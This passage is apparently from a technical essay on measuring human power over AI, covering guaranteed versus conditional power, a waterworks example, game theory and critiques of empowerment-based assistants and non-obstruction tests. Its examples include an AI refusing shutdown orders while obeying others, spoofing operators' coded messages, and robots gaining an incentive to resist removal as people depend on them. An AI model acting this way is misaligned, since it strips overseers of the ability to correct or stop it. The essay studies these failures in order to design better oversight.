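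Counting outcomes does not measure the ability to prevent one. Wang covers this by asking whether a group can make a given statement true and whether the group can make it false. A group that can do both has "full control", one that can do neither has "full inability", and one that can only make the statement false has "adverse determination", which amounts to a veto. With hand valves for two settings and a lock, the operators have full control over whether the evening's setting is 1. They cannot bring about setting 7 against the AI's will, but they can prevent it by choosing setting 1. If setting 7 would flood the lower part of the town, this veto may be their most important power. Without the lock they lose the veto, since the AI could choose setting 7 and hold it there.

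Wang also applies the idea to containing an AI. In Wang's view, a design that prevents an AI from forcing a breach of its own containment is not enough if the AI can still guarantee that no breach happens, because it could use that ability as leverage. He suggests that a strict design should leave the AI unable to guarantee either outcome.

### Removal, opposition and idleness

Without a lock, the operators have 1 bit of power if the AI is removed and 0 bits if it opposes them, because an opposing AI can undo what they do.

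Control engineers study the same problem in machinery. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) is motivated by an event on the International Space Station, in which a module lost control of some of its thrusters and the station had to use others to counteract them. If the faulty thrusters had stopped firing, there would have been no thrust to counteract.

A thruster that pushes the wrong way can hinder a station much more than one that dies. Suppose the healthy thrusters can together push with a force of 3 in either direction, and the faulty one can push with a force of 1. Suppose also that the station's speed is proportional to the total force, and that a manoeuvre takes an hour with everything working. If the faulty thruster dies, the force falls to 3 and the manoeuvre takes 80 minutes. If it pushes the wrong way, the force falls to 2 and the manoeuvre takes two hours.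 If the faulty thruster instead has a force of 3 and the healthy ones have 1, the manoeuvre takes four hours when the faulty thruster dies, but the station can never complete it when that thruster pushes the wrong way.

*Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022) similarly compares the time a healthy system needs to reach a target with the time it needs after the worst possible interference. According to the paper, a system might still be able to reach every target but take so long that the ability is useless. The same applies to people's power over an AI. If operators could always restore the right setting, but only after a month, they would have lost that power over a one-day horizon.

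According to *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022), the usual methods for handling faults do not cover this situation. Robust control, which designs a system to tolerate disturbances, works only when they are much smaller than the forces under its control. Adaptive control must estimate unknown quantities before they change much, which may be impossible when a faulty part behaves erratically. Existing fault-tolerance theory leaves out parts that can still act with their full strength. An AI that stops cooperating can also still act with its full strength, so a safety case that treats it as a source of small errors or as a dead component will overestimate what people can do.

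Removing the AI can still leave people with less power than leaving it idle. Suppose the hand valves are too stiff to turn without hydraulic pressure, and the AI's control cabinet keeps the pressure up even while the AI does nothing. With the AI idle, the operators have 1 bit of power. If the supplier removes the AI and its cabinet, the valves no longer turn, so fallback power is 0 bits and the dependence gap rises from 2 bits to 3.

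Guaranteed power is then higher than fallback power if there is a lock and the AI cannot switch off the cabinet. If the AI can switch it off, Π includes doing so, and guaranteed power is also 0 bits. Fallback power is therefore not always the higher of the two, and computing it requires a list of what would be removed along with the AI.

### Who moves first

In the waterworks example, the AI always acts after it has seen the order, so the example can't show how the outcome depends on who moves first. Matching Pennies, a smaller example from game theory, can show this. A human and an AI each pick A or B, and the outcome is "match" if the picks are the same and "differ" if they are not.

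If the AI picks first and the human sees its pick, she can copy it to get a match or pick the other letter to get a difference, so she has 1 bit of power whatever the AI does. If she picks first and the AI sees her pick, the AI can match her every time, so her guaranteed power is 0 bits. If neither sees the other's pick, neither can force a match or a difference. Wang uses this case as an example of full inability for each player alone, although the two together have full control.

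When neither sees the other's pick, the human's capacity depends on the AI's habits:

- If the AI always picks A, and she knows this, she has 1 bit.
- If it picks A three times in four, she has 0.19 bits.
- If it picks A or B with equal probability, she has 0 bits, because either of her picks produces a match half the time.

A person can know the AI's policy without knowing which option it will pick. Heitzig and Potham count unpredictability against a person's power, so their measure, with the settings they recommend, gives −1 bit when the AI picks A or B with equal probability and 0 bits when the outcome is always a match.

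Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, found the same ambiguity in the claim that a group of players "can actually achieve" something. He defined two kinds of effectiveness and showed that they differ. In their usual modern form, a group is α-effective for a set of outcomes X if it has one strategy that leads to X against everything the others might do. It is β-effective for X if, for everything the others might do, it has some strategy that leads to X. With a for the human's choice, b for the AI's and o(a, b) for the outcome,

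$$\alpha:\ \exists a\ \forall b\ \ o(a,b) \in X \qquad\qquad \beta:\ \forall b\ \exists a\ \ o(a,b) \in X$$

The human is β-effective for "match" and for "differ", but α-effective for neither. Anyone who is α-effective for an outcome is also β-effective for it, because a strategy that works whatever the others do also works as a reply to any particular choice they make. β-effectiveness is useful in practice only to someone who can see what the others are doing in time to reply.

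A calculation can include this advantage by treating rules for replying as actions. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) uses this method to model a player who moves second. In Matching Pennies, the human then has four actions: always pick A, always pick B, copy the AI, or pick the letter the AI did not. She can guarantee a match by copying and a difference by picking the other letter, so she is now α-effective for both.

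Control engineers normally assume that people can see what the faulty part is doing. They call a target "resiliently reachable" if, for any behaviour of the faulty part, some control leads to the target. This is β-effectiveness. *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (2021) reports an earlier finding that a controller with live readings of the faulty part is considerably more effective than a robust controller without them. So showing operators the AI's valve movements might increase their guaranteed power without any change to the AI or its motors, provided that they could respond before the AI responded to them. They usually couldn't if the AI reacted in milliseconds.

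An AI can also give up this advantage voluntarily. Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI that maximises human power does at least as well by binding itself in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. The AI's behaviour is the same, but the person can now plan around it, which usually makes her better able to attain her goals. The result depends on the AI being unable to break the commitment, because otherwise the commitment is only a forecast of what the AI will do.

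Matching Pennies also shows that one player may be unable to force an outcome even when the other cannot prevent it. A two-player game is called determined if, for every set of outcomes, either one player can force the result into the set or the other can force it out. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) gives this characterisation, with computer-checked proofs. Matching Pennies with hidden picks is not determined. Wang proves that if a group has full control over something, everyone outside the group is fully unable to decide it, but outsiders can also be fully unable to decide something the group does not fully control. It therefore does not follow that an AI can guarantee an outcome just because people no longer can.

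### When people do not know the policy

C(π) is the capacity for a known policy, but real operators might not know which policy their AI has. Information theorists have two models for this. A compound channel has unknown but fixed behaviour, while an arbitrarily varying channel can change at every use, as if an adversary were choosing its behaviour. *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Chaudhuri, Sangwan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in a model where an unknown condition stays fixed while an adversary varies everything else.

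We can set aside the hand valves and assume that the AI either obeys each order or delivers its mirror image, so that an order for setting 1 produces 8, an order for 2 produces 7, and so on. If the AI does the same thing every day, this is a compound channel. The operators can order setting 3 once and see whether they get 3 or 6. After that, they can choose their orders to get any setting they want, which gives them 3 bits a day.

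If the AI may change between obeying and mirroring every morning, the test is worthless. The formula for an arbitrarily varying channel is

$$\max_{p(a)}\ \min_{\pi \in \overline{\Pi}}\ I(A;S)$$

where Π̄ contains every policy in Π and every random mixture of them. The mixtures matter because the AI could toss a coin each morning. When it does, an order for setting 3 produces 3 or 6 with equal probability, and so does an order for setting 6. The operators can still choose among four pairs of settings (1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5), so their capacity is 2 bits, although they cannot be sure of getting any particular setting. Capacity gives credit for narrowing down the outcome, even to someone who cares only about getting setting 3.

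If Π includes all random mixtures, this formula gives the same value as the minimum of C(π), by the minimax theorem from game theory. Guaranteed power is then a capacity that information theorists already know how to compute. If Π leaves the mixtures out, the minimum may be too high. In Matching Pennies with hidden picks, "always A" and "always B" each leave the human with 1 bit of power when considered alone, and only the even mixture reduces her power to zero.

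The formula also depends on what the AI knows. In one example, the operators and the AI each put an unsigned slip marked 1 or 2 in a tray each day, and a technician reads both. He knows what the operators wrote only if the slips match, because otherwise he cannot tell whose slip is whose. If the AI marks its slips at random, the formula gives 0.5 bits a day, which the operators can use by encoding a longer message over many days.

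But if the AI knows the code, it can use its own slips to spell out a different valid message. The technician then has two valid messages and can't tell which is genuine, so the capacity is zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues call a channel open to this attack "symmetrizable". If the operators and the technician choose a code at random and keep it secret from the AI, the capacity is 0.5 bits again, but this power lasts only as long as the AI does not learn the code.

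### How averages hide a refusal

Suppose that the waterworks has no hand valves and that the AI ignores 1 per cent of orders at random. On those days it leaves everything as it was, and the gauge shows "unchanged", which counts as a ninth outcome. The operators' capacity is

$$0.99 \times \log_2 8 = 0.99 \times 3 = 2.97 \text{ bits}$$

which is almost the same as with a perfectly obedient AI. Their guaranteed power is nevertheless 0 bits if Π includes ignoring every order. An AI that can ignore one order can ignore them all, and the operators have no other way to reach the valves.

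Another AI could produce the same average in a more dangerous way. If there is a 99 per cent chance that it will always obey and a 1 per cent chance that it will always refuse, the operators' power is again 2.97 bits on average. The AI that ignores orders at random leaves them without control of the water for three or four days a year, and the chance that it ignores ten orders in a row is one in 10^20. But there is a 1 per cent chance that the other AI never lets them control the water again.

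Capacity can also stay the same when an AI refuses an order every time. If an order to shut the AI down replaces setting 8, an AI that obeys all eight orders gives the operators 3 bits. An AI that obeys the other seven orders perfectly but always ignores the shutdown order, leaving the system "unchanged", also gives them 3 bits, because the eight orders still have eight distinguishable results. Even if "unchanged" does not count as a separate outcome, seven outcomes remain, which gives 2.81 bits.

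By this measure, an AI that refuses every shutdown order leaves people with more power than one that overlooks an occasional order at random. The figure is correct as a capacity, since the operators can still make eight different things happen. It is misleading as a measure of control because they have lost the outcome they would need if the AI started to misbehave. This loss would show up in a separate calculation that counts only whether the AI is running or off, which gives 1 bit if the AI accepts shutdown and 0 bits if it refuses.

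*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts the damage that malfunctioning technology usually causes with the damage from strategic agents whose objectives conflict with people's. A worn valve is no more likely to fail when failure would do the most harm, but such an agent has a reason to obey nearly every order and refuse the few that would stop it. An average over all orders gives those few orders very little weight.

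### Which AI behaviours to include

Guaranteed power depends on which behaviours Π contains. Adding one can lower guaranteed power but never raise it. If Π contains only the policy people expect, guaranteed power equals conditional power and discretionary power is zero by definition. A supplier could therefore leave every kind of refusal out of Π and claim that its customers have no discretionary power.

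The most cautious choice is to include everything the AI could physically do. An engineer can then establish much of Π from the drawings without guessing at the AI's motives. The lock secures 1 bit whether the AI is hostile, confused or friendly. The drawback is that the answer will often be zero, and a measure that gives zero for almost every arrangement doesn't help in choosing between them. It may also be zero for a town with no AI, because any employee with a key could sabotage the valves, just as Simpson's villagers could overpower any one neighbour.

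What an AI could physically do also depends on its abilities and the time allowed. An AI that can talk might persuade the operators to leave the hand valves alone, and one with a bank account might pay someone to cut the lock. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that an AI that does not seek power may still do great harm, but that this harm is more easily limited by the power it already has. For such an AI, the present motors and valves may be a reasonable boundary for Π. For an AI that does seek power, the boundary has to include whatever it could acquire by the end of the period.

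The alternative is to include only plausible policies. This avoids counting every imaginable disaster, but someone has to decide what is plausible, and the AI's record is weak evidence of how it would respond to orders nobody has given yet. Any cut-off also makes the result jump. Guaranteed power can fall from 3 bits to zero when the estimated probability of a policy that would leave people with no power rises from just below the cut-off to just above it.

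Assumptions about what the AI knows can be as important as assumptions about its motives. *Quadratically Constrained Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2018) classifies jammers, who try to disrupt a radio message, by what they know of the transmitted signal. An "oblivious" jammer knows nothing of it, a "causal" one knows only what it has seen so far, and an "omniscient" one knows the whole signal in advance. Against an omniscient jammer, communication is possible only if the sender has more than twice the jammer's power. An AI that reads the operators' plans for the coming month is close to omniscient in this sense, so Π should include policies that exploit those plans. Keeping the plans on paper might shrink Π without any change to the AI.

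A weighted mix assigns each policy a probability and averages C(π) with those probabilities as weights. This avoids a sharp cut-off, so the result changes smoothly as the evidence changes, and it includes behaviours too unlikely for a list of plausible ones. Heitzig and Potham similarly propose that an AI could plan for a small chance of its own failure or corruption. But the average is the same 2.97 bits for an AI that ignores one order in a hundred and for one with a 1 per cent chance of refusing for ever. The average's accuracy also depends on the probabilities, and the probability of a strategic refusal is the least certain.

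Reporting guaranteed power for several sets, each larger than the last, is more informative. In the waterworks with hand valves for two settings and no lock, guaranteed power is 3 bits if Π contains only full obedience. Adding policies that ignore orders but never touch the hand valves reduces it to 1 bit, and adding policies that move the hand valves back reduces it to zero. The inspector can then see how many bits depend on each assumption about the AI and what could replace that assumption. A lock would secure the 1 bit from the hand valves whatever the AI's motives. The other 2 bits depend on the AI's willingness to obey until the town builds another way to reach settings 3 to 8 and puts that behind the lock too.

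## What earlier measures assume about the AI

Since 2017, several research groups have designed robots and software assistants to increase human power. Most of them assumed, when calculating that power, that the assistant would keep helping. An assistant that makes itself indispensable can still score well, because the calculation always includes its help and so does not count what people would lose without it.

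*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects, or it could pick her up and carry her. Suppose the hallway connects four rooms, including the one she is in. Whether the robot clears the hallway or carries her to any room she points to, she can reach all four rooms, which gives her 2 bits of power. A measure that assumes the robot cooperates therefore scores the two cases the same, even though, if the robot broke down, she would still have 2 bits in the cleared hallway but 0 bits in the blocked one.

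### The robot as part of the environment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted a rule of conduct that a robot could follow without understanding language. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined laws that require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself. Salge and Polani proposed a channel capacity in place of each law:

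$$E_{\text{human}} = \max I(A_h; S_h) \qquad E_{\text{transfer}} = \max I(A_h; S_r) \qquad E_{\text{robot}} = \max I(A_r; S_r)$$

Here A stands for an agent's actions and S for what its sensors later register, and h and r mark the human and the robot. The second quantity, transfer empowerment, is the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses. The robot picks actions that raise some combination of the three quantities.

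When the robot computes human empowerment, it treats itself as part of the person's environment. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot moves there. The calculation assumes that the robot will stay there while she walks past. Over the period the calculation covers, her empowerment would be the same whether the robot switched the laser off permanently or had to return to the beam each time she wanted to pass.

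In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her, which raises transfer empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that the robot's reactions need not match her actions closely. If it reacts consistently, she can learn the pattern and use her movements as commands. The measure therefore assumes cooperation in the sense of predictable behavior, and an AI that reliably carried out the mirror image of every order would also meet that assumption.

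In a computer game, a software companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated everything the player might do, including shooting it, as equally likely. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues then changed only this assumption, adding "trust" that the player would never take an action that removed all of the companion's empowerment. The companion became less inclined to flee, although the player's weapon was as dangerous as before. The calculated power of humans near a strong AI would rise in the same way if the calculation left out the AI's most harmful actions.

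Salge and Polani see a robot's survival as useful to people. They note that shutting down a robot that is performing a vital function can cause harm, and they suggest that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would learn to protect itself. In their thought experiment, a robot must choose between scratching one person and letting every robot on earth be destroyed. They think scratching the person could be the better choice, because people would otherwise lose the help of all those robots.

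A short calculation shows how this reason for self-protection grows with dependence. Suppose there is a probability p that the robot stops working before the horizon. Average human power is then

$$(1-p)\,E_{\text{cond}} + p\,E_{\text{fall}} = E_{\text{cond}} - p \times \text{dependence gap}$$

The robot gains nothing by reducing p if the dependence gap is zero, but if the gap is 3 bits, as at a waterworks without hand valves, cutting p from 10 per cent to zero adds 0.3 bits to the average. A robot that has made people depend on it therefore has more reason to resist removal. The same formula rewards a robot for raising fallback power, but only in proportion to p. When p is 1 per cent, an extra bit of fallback power adds 0.01 bits to the average, and a robot that expects never to fail has no reason to provide it.

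Their method also fixes each sequence of human actions in advance, so the person cannot change course after seeing what the robot does. Salge and Polani acknowledge this limit and call for a version in which agents can react to each other. The current calculation leaves out the power of someone who could notice a refusal and respond to it in time.

### Assistance via empowerment

Du and her co-authors turned human empowerment into a training signal. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment or AvE, adds it to whatever other reward the assistant receives:

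$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \times E_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c_emp sets the weight on human empowerment. The assistant does not need to know what the person wants.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant could move the blocks. They compared AvE with an assistant that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. With the person in the centre of the grid and blocks on all four sides, the results over 100 trials were:

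| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| AvE | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new and neither made progress. AvE was slower than successful goal inference but did not get stuck this way.

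The assistant estimated empowerment on the grid by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. If the assistant stands still in those futures, the estimate is close to fallback power, and clearing a path scores better than offering continual help. If it keeps moving blocks, the estimate also counts some options that are the assistant's rather than the person's. Either way, a block stays where the assistant leaves it, so a cleared path would survive the assistant's removal, but not the assistant turning against the person, because it could push the block back.

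The next experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from each position and used the variance of their end points instead. Du and her co-authors note that the player and the copilot control the same craft, which couples their empowerment. The variance therefore measures the range of places the *craft* could reach, and it stays the same if the copilot ignores the player.

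Twenty people flew 50 games with an AvE copilot and 50 with an ordinary one. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with AvE and 17 per cent with the ordinary one. They also agreed more strongly that the AvE copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher on average for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

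When c_emp was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering scores well because the craft can still go almost anywhere, but the player cannot land it. The score rewarded this noncooperation because it counted the copilot's options together with the player's.

The trials with simulated pilots show another way the copilot's contribution can look like the pilot's. A pilot that never touched the controls landed 9.7 per cent of the time with the best AvE copilot and never landed without a copilot. In Barry's terms those landings were luck, since the pilot did not try. The experiment with people compared two copilots while both were working, so it did not measure what players could do against a copilot that opposed them, or how well they flew alone after 100 assisted games.

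### Power under the policies people and robots actually follow

The variance used in *Lunar Lander* becomes less useful in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with a quantity that an assistant can learn from experience, called effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

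Here π_H is the human's policy, π_R is the robot's, a is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant future. The formula explicitly assumes that the robot follows π_R.

It also assumes that the human follows the policy π_H, whereas ordinary empowerment takes a maximum over everything she might do. Water operators who always order setting 3 therefore score zero. If they order all eight settings equally often, they score 3 bits, even when the obedient AI has disabled their hand valves.

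Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) estimates this quantity by training the assistant to make two predictions about the future, one with the human's latest action and one without it. The assistant's reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction, so it learns to put the world into states where the human's actions make more difference.

The paper also proves that more effective empowerment guarantees more success on average:

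$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

J is the average reward people obtain, and β describes how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones. The proof requires a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and human goals spread evenly over those states. Both sides of the inequality depend on the robot's policy, so the theorem guarantees people a minimum reward while the robot follows π_R, but not if the robot changes its policy or disappears.

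On the easiest version of the grid task, ESR eventually matched AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, ESR scored 91.3, a random assistant 69.3 and AvE 5.1. All these tests used simulated people, and the paper notes that real people might behave differently.

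In one *Overcooked* kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead gives the human's choice a larger effect. An assistant could also increase that effect by withholding help until the human asks, and by becoming the only way for the human to get what they ask for. Effective empowerment counts this larger effect in full as long as the assistant responds.

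The paper warns that developers could reverse the sign of the objective and train an assistant to minimise someone's empowerment, for example to handicap a political opponent. Someone who relied on an ESR assistant would be vulnerable to such a change, and a score computed before the change would not reflect this risk.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed comparing what people can attain with an AI switched on and with it off. He called an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on does not make people worse at pursuing any goal in the set:

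$$V_P(\text{on}, \pi) \geq V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the set}$$

V_P is how well people can expect to do if they pursue goal P as best they can, and π is the AI's policy. Turner's example of a highly obstructive AI is one that maximises the number of paperclips, since it would leave people unable to achieve anything else. The set of goals can leave out those that people would want an AI to block, such as torture.

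This test includes a removal assumption, which the scores for assistants lacked. But an AI can pass it while everything it adds remains at its discretion. The waterworks shows how, with hand valves for two settings and no lock:

1. With the AI off, the operators can attain settings 1 and 2 by hand.
2. With the AI on and obedient, they can attain all eight. None of the eight goals has become harder to attain, so the AI passes.
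3. The six new settings depend on the AI's motors. The AI could refuse to provide them, so the whole gain of 2 bits is discretionary.
4. The AI could also move the hand valves back. The 1 bit that the operators had before they switched it on is now discretionary too.

Their guaranteed power falls from 1 bit to zero when the AI is turned on. The test does not detect this fall because it compares the off state only with the policy the AI is following.

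If people repeat the test over the years, dependence makes it easier to pass. In the first year, an AI that held setting 1 whatever anyone ordered would fail, because operators who wanted setting 2 would do better with it off. If nobody could work the hand valves twenty years later, the system would return to setting 1 and stay there whenever the AI was off. The same disobedient AI would then pass, since switching it on would leave nobody worse off. To avoid this, the town would have to keep comparing the AI's results with what people could do in the first year with it off.

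The comparison also requires deciding what "off" means. If people would respond to a failed AI by starting a similar one, the off state still includes an AI's help. Turner answered this objection by asking what people could achieve on their own over a limited period, such as a month. That is close to fallback power if the calculation uses the skills and equipment people have at the time.

Turner's test describes what would happen under the AI's actual policy. He did not offer it as proof that an AI is safe, and he recognised that people would struggle to establish in advance that an AI was non-obstructive. He therefore recommended making AI corrigible as a precaution. In his simplified setting, though, an AI that greatly increased people's power would count as a success even if it could not be corrected. Anyone who cares about guaranteed power would disagree, because such an AI could later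 take that power away.

### Baselines that measure the AI's own options

Impact measures penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. They compare the results of its actions with a baseline, often what would have happened if it had done nothing. This resembles a removal test, but an AI that does nothing is still present and may still provide services, such as the hydraulic pressure at the waterworks.

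Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an AI for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s_{\text{base}}, s) - R(s_{\text{now}}, s),\, 0\big)$$

R(x, s) measures how easily the AI can get from state x to state s, and N is the number of states. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses a list of extra goals instead. It penalises an action a for changing how well the AI could pursue them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

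$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \big|Q_i(x,a) - Q_i(x,\varnothing)\big|$$

Q_i is the AI's expected success at goal i. Heitzig and Potham point out that both measures work from the AI's perspective and do not measure what people can do.

If the AI padlocks the hand valves and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, with only a brief delay to open the padlock, so both penalties are close to zero. But the operators' fallback power drops from 1 bit to zero if the key disappears with the AI. If the AI instead installs the lock on its own motors, the operators' guaranteed power rises to 1 bit, but the AI can no longer reach some states against their wishes. Either measure could penalise it for installing the lock if its model includes people who use the valves.

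Attainable utility preservation gives people some indirect protection. It penalises increases in the AI's abilities as well as decreases, which discourages the AI from acquiring the means to overpower anyone. But its usual baseline resets at each step. If an AI slowly made its operators dependent on it, the measure would compare each day's actions with doing nothing that day, and the skills the operators had lost over the previous twenty years would already be part of the baseline.

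A baseline can instead measure human options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares the effective empowerment of a bystander, someone the assistant is not trying to help, with and without assistance to the user. In its example, the bystander's actions lead to several different futures when the assistant does not help its user, but all lead to the same future when the assistant helps. If an idle assistant can be treated as an absent one, the bystander has a negative dependence gap.

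This comparison detects harm that a score for the user alone would miss. It would not detect the user's dependence on the robot, because the user's power rises above the baseline whether the robot clears the hallway or carries the user down it. Telling these two cases apart would require removing the robot *after* it had helped, when the hallway is either clear or still blocked.

### Average power over many goals

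Turner also developed a measure called POWER, which is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. With one agent, it depends on the agent's situation and on which goals the distribution makes likely. With several agents, it also depends on the others' policies. The usual extension fixes those policies and asks how well the remaining agent could do in response:

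$$\text{POWER}_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[\max_{\pi_h} V_P(\pi_h, \pi)\right]$$

D is the distribution of goals, π_h is the human's policy and π is the AI's. This simplified form omits the full definition's scaling for time.

If the operators are equally likely to want any of the eight settings, their POWER is 1 when the AI obeys or reliably delivers the mirror image of every order. Their POWER falls to 0.25 if someone removes the AI, because the operators can reach only two settings by hand. It is 0.125 if the AI keeps setting 4 whatever the operators do.

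Their empowerment in that last case would be zero. POWER differs because it counts an outcome that people want even if they did nothing to bring it about. The measure shows clearly that human power changes with the AI's policy, but a high value can come from what Barry called luck.

POWER can be used with any of the three assumptions, depending on the policy the researcher chooses. The other measures are less flexible. In the table, "idle" means that the AI is present but takes no action, which only approximates removing it.

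| Measure | Cooperation | Noncooperation | Removal | Can an indispensable AI score well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment, Salge and Polani | Yes, through the robot's predicted behaviour | No | Only if the model includes the robot's failure | Yes |
| AvE in *Lunar Lander*, Du and colleagues | Yes, by treating player and copilot as one pilot | No | No | Yes |
| Effective empowerment, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Yes, under the robot's actual policy | No | No | Yes |
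| Bystander comparison, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | Yes | No | Idle | Yes, if bystanders lose nothing |
| Non-obstruction | Yes, under the AI's actual policy | No | Yes, as a minimum | Yes |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation | Measure the AI's options | No | Idle | Yes, if its own options change little |
| POWER with several agents | If the chosen policy is the expected one | If the chosen policy is hostile | If the model leaves out the AI | Yes, under the expected policy |

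## An AI objective built on human power, worked through

Heitzig and Potham go further than most of this earlier work. They make human power an AI's only aim, derive a formula for it from stated requirements, and work out how an AI following that formula would treat its own off switch. Their "robot" can be any AI system. It acts to keep many possible goals within people's reach, now and in the future. It gets no reward for completing tasks and never tries to learn what a particular person wants.

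### From goals to bits

For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is a set of states in which a person has what they want, such as "setting 3 this evening". The robot has a list of possible goals and a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each of them. For each goal g, it calculates the person's goal-attainment capability in the present state s:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is attained in } s \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,C_g(s') \mid \pi_h(g), \pi_r\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

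Here s′ is the next state, π_h(g) is what the person does when they want g, and π_r is the robot's policy. The factor γ_h, slightly below 1, discounts for delay, and a goal not reached by the time the process ends counts as zero. C is therefore the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal. With γ_h at 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of about 0.97.

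The person's power combines these capabilities:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta} \qquad \text{with } \zeta = 2$$

Squaring the capabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in all, can get any one of them with probability ½, and so has log2(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Without the squaring, both would have 1 bit. The authors' requirements imply only that the exponent ζ is above 1, and they choose 2 partly for its symmetry. With ζ = 2 and k possible goals, full control gives log2 k bits and pure chance gives −log2 k. Leaving aside the short wait until evening, the water operators have 3 bits if the AI obeys, 0 bits if it always holds setting 4, and −3 bits if it picks a setting at random whatever they order.

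The person in the robot's model makes mistakes, so more options aren't always better. In a standard model of error-prone choice, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. This gives six options at β = 2. Mistakes also make it useful for the robot to check orders. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and γ_h is 0.99, the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. This raises the person's capability for each of two goals from 0.89 to 0.96, but a second request would lose more through delay than it gained by preventing errors.

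With several people, the robot's objective gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, but an example with one person is enough to show how the objective treats dependence.

### The robot's help counts in full

The score is a form of conditional power because π_r is part of C. It does not depend on whether the robot could refuse or whether people could manage without the robot.

The 2025 version uses a worst-case assumption to predict what a person will do, but not to score their power. When predicting, the robot in Heitzig and Potham assumes the person expects it to take whichever action is worst for their goal, among those it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not for realism. The robot then scores the person's power using its actual policy, so the score gives full credit for help that the person, as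 modeled, does not count on.

The 2025 version also reports an experiment in which a robot and a simulated human shared a small grid. A locked door that the human could not open stood between the human and a green square. The robot did not know that the green square was the human's goal, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how a human would move towards each cell, then learned its own policy from the power score alone. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

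This shows that a robot pursuing the score can give useful help without guessing what the person wants. It shows less about dependence, because unlocking a door is help that lasts. The robot did not have the option to keep the key and open the door on request, which would have scored nearly as well.

The 2026 paper adds no experiments and leaves large-scale tests to a companion paper, but methods for calculating empowerment in richer worlds are improving. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach states from which they could carry out many different skills, and one agent built a house in the survival game Crafter. But these agents increase their own empowerment. A robot that increased a person's empowerment would also need a model of that person's behaviour, and its score would depend on how good the model was.

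### What a commitment changes

A robot with this objective has a reason to tie its own hands. In the 2025 version's example, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B and can press one of two buttons. The robot has three main courses open to it:

- It can do task A without waiting. The person gets A for certain and cannot get B, which gives 0 bits.
- It can privately plan to do A after button 1 and B after button 2. The person does not know the plan and presses a button at random, so each goal has a capability of one half, which gives −1 bit.
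- It can bind itself to the same plan and tell the person. A person who never presses the wrong button can then get either task, which gives 1 bit.

The robot's behaviour is identical in the last two cases. The whole difference of 2 bits comes from what the person knows.

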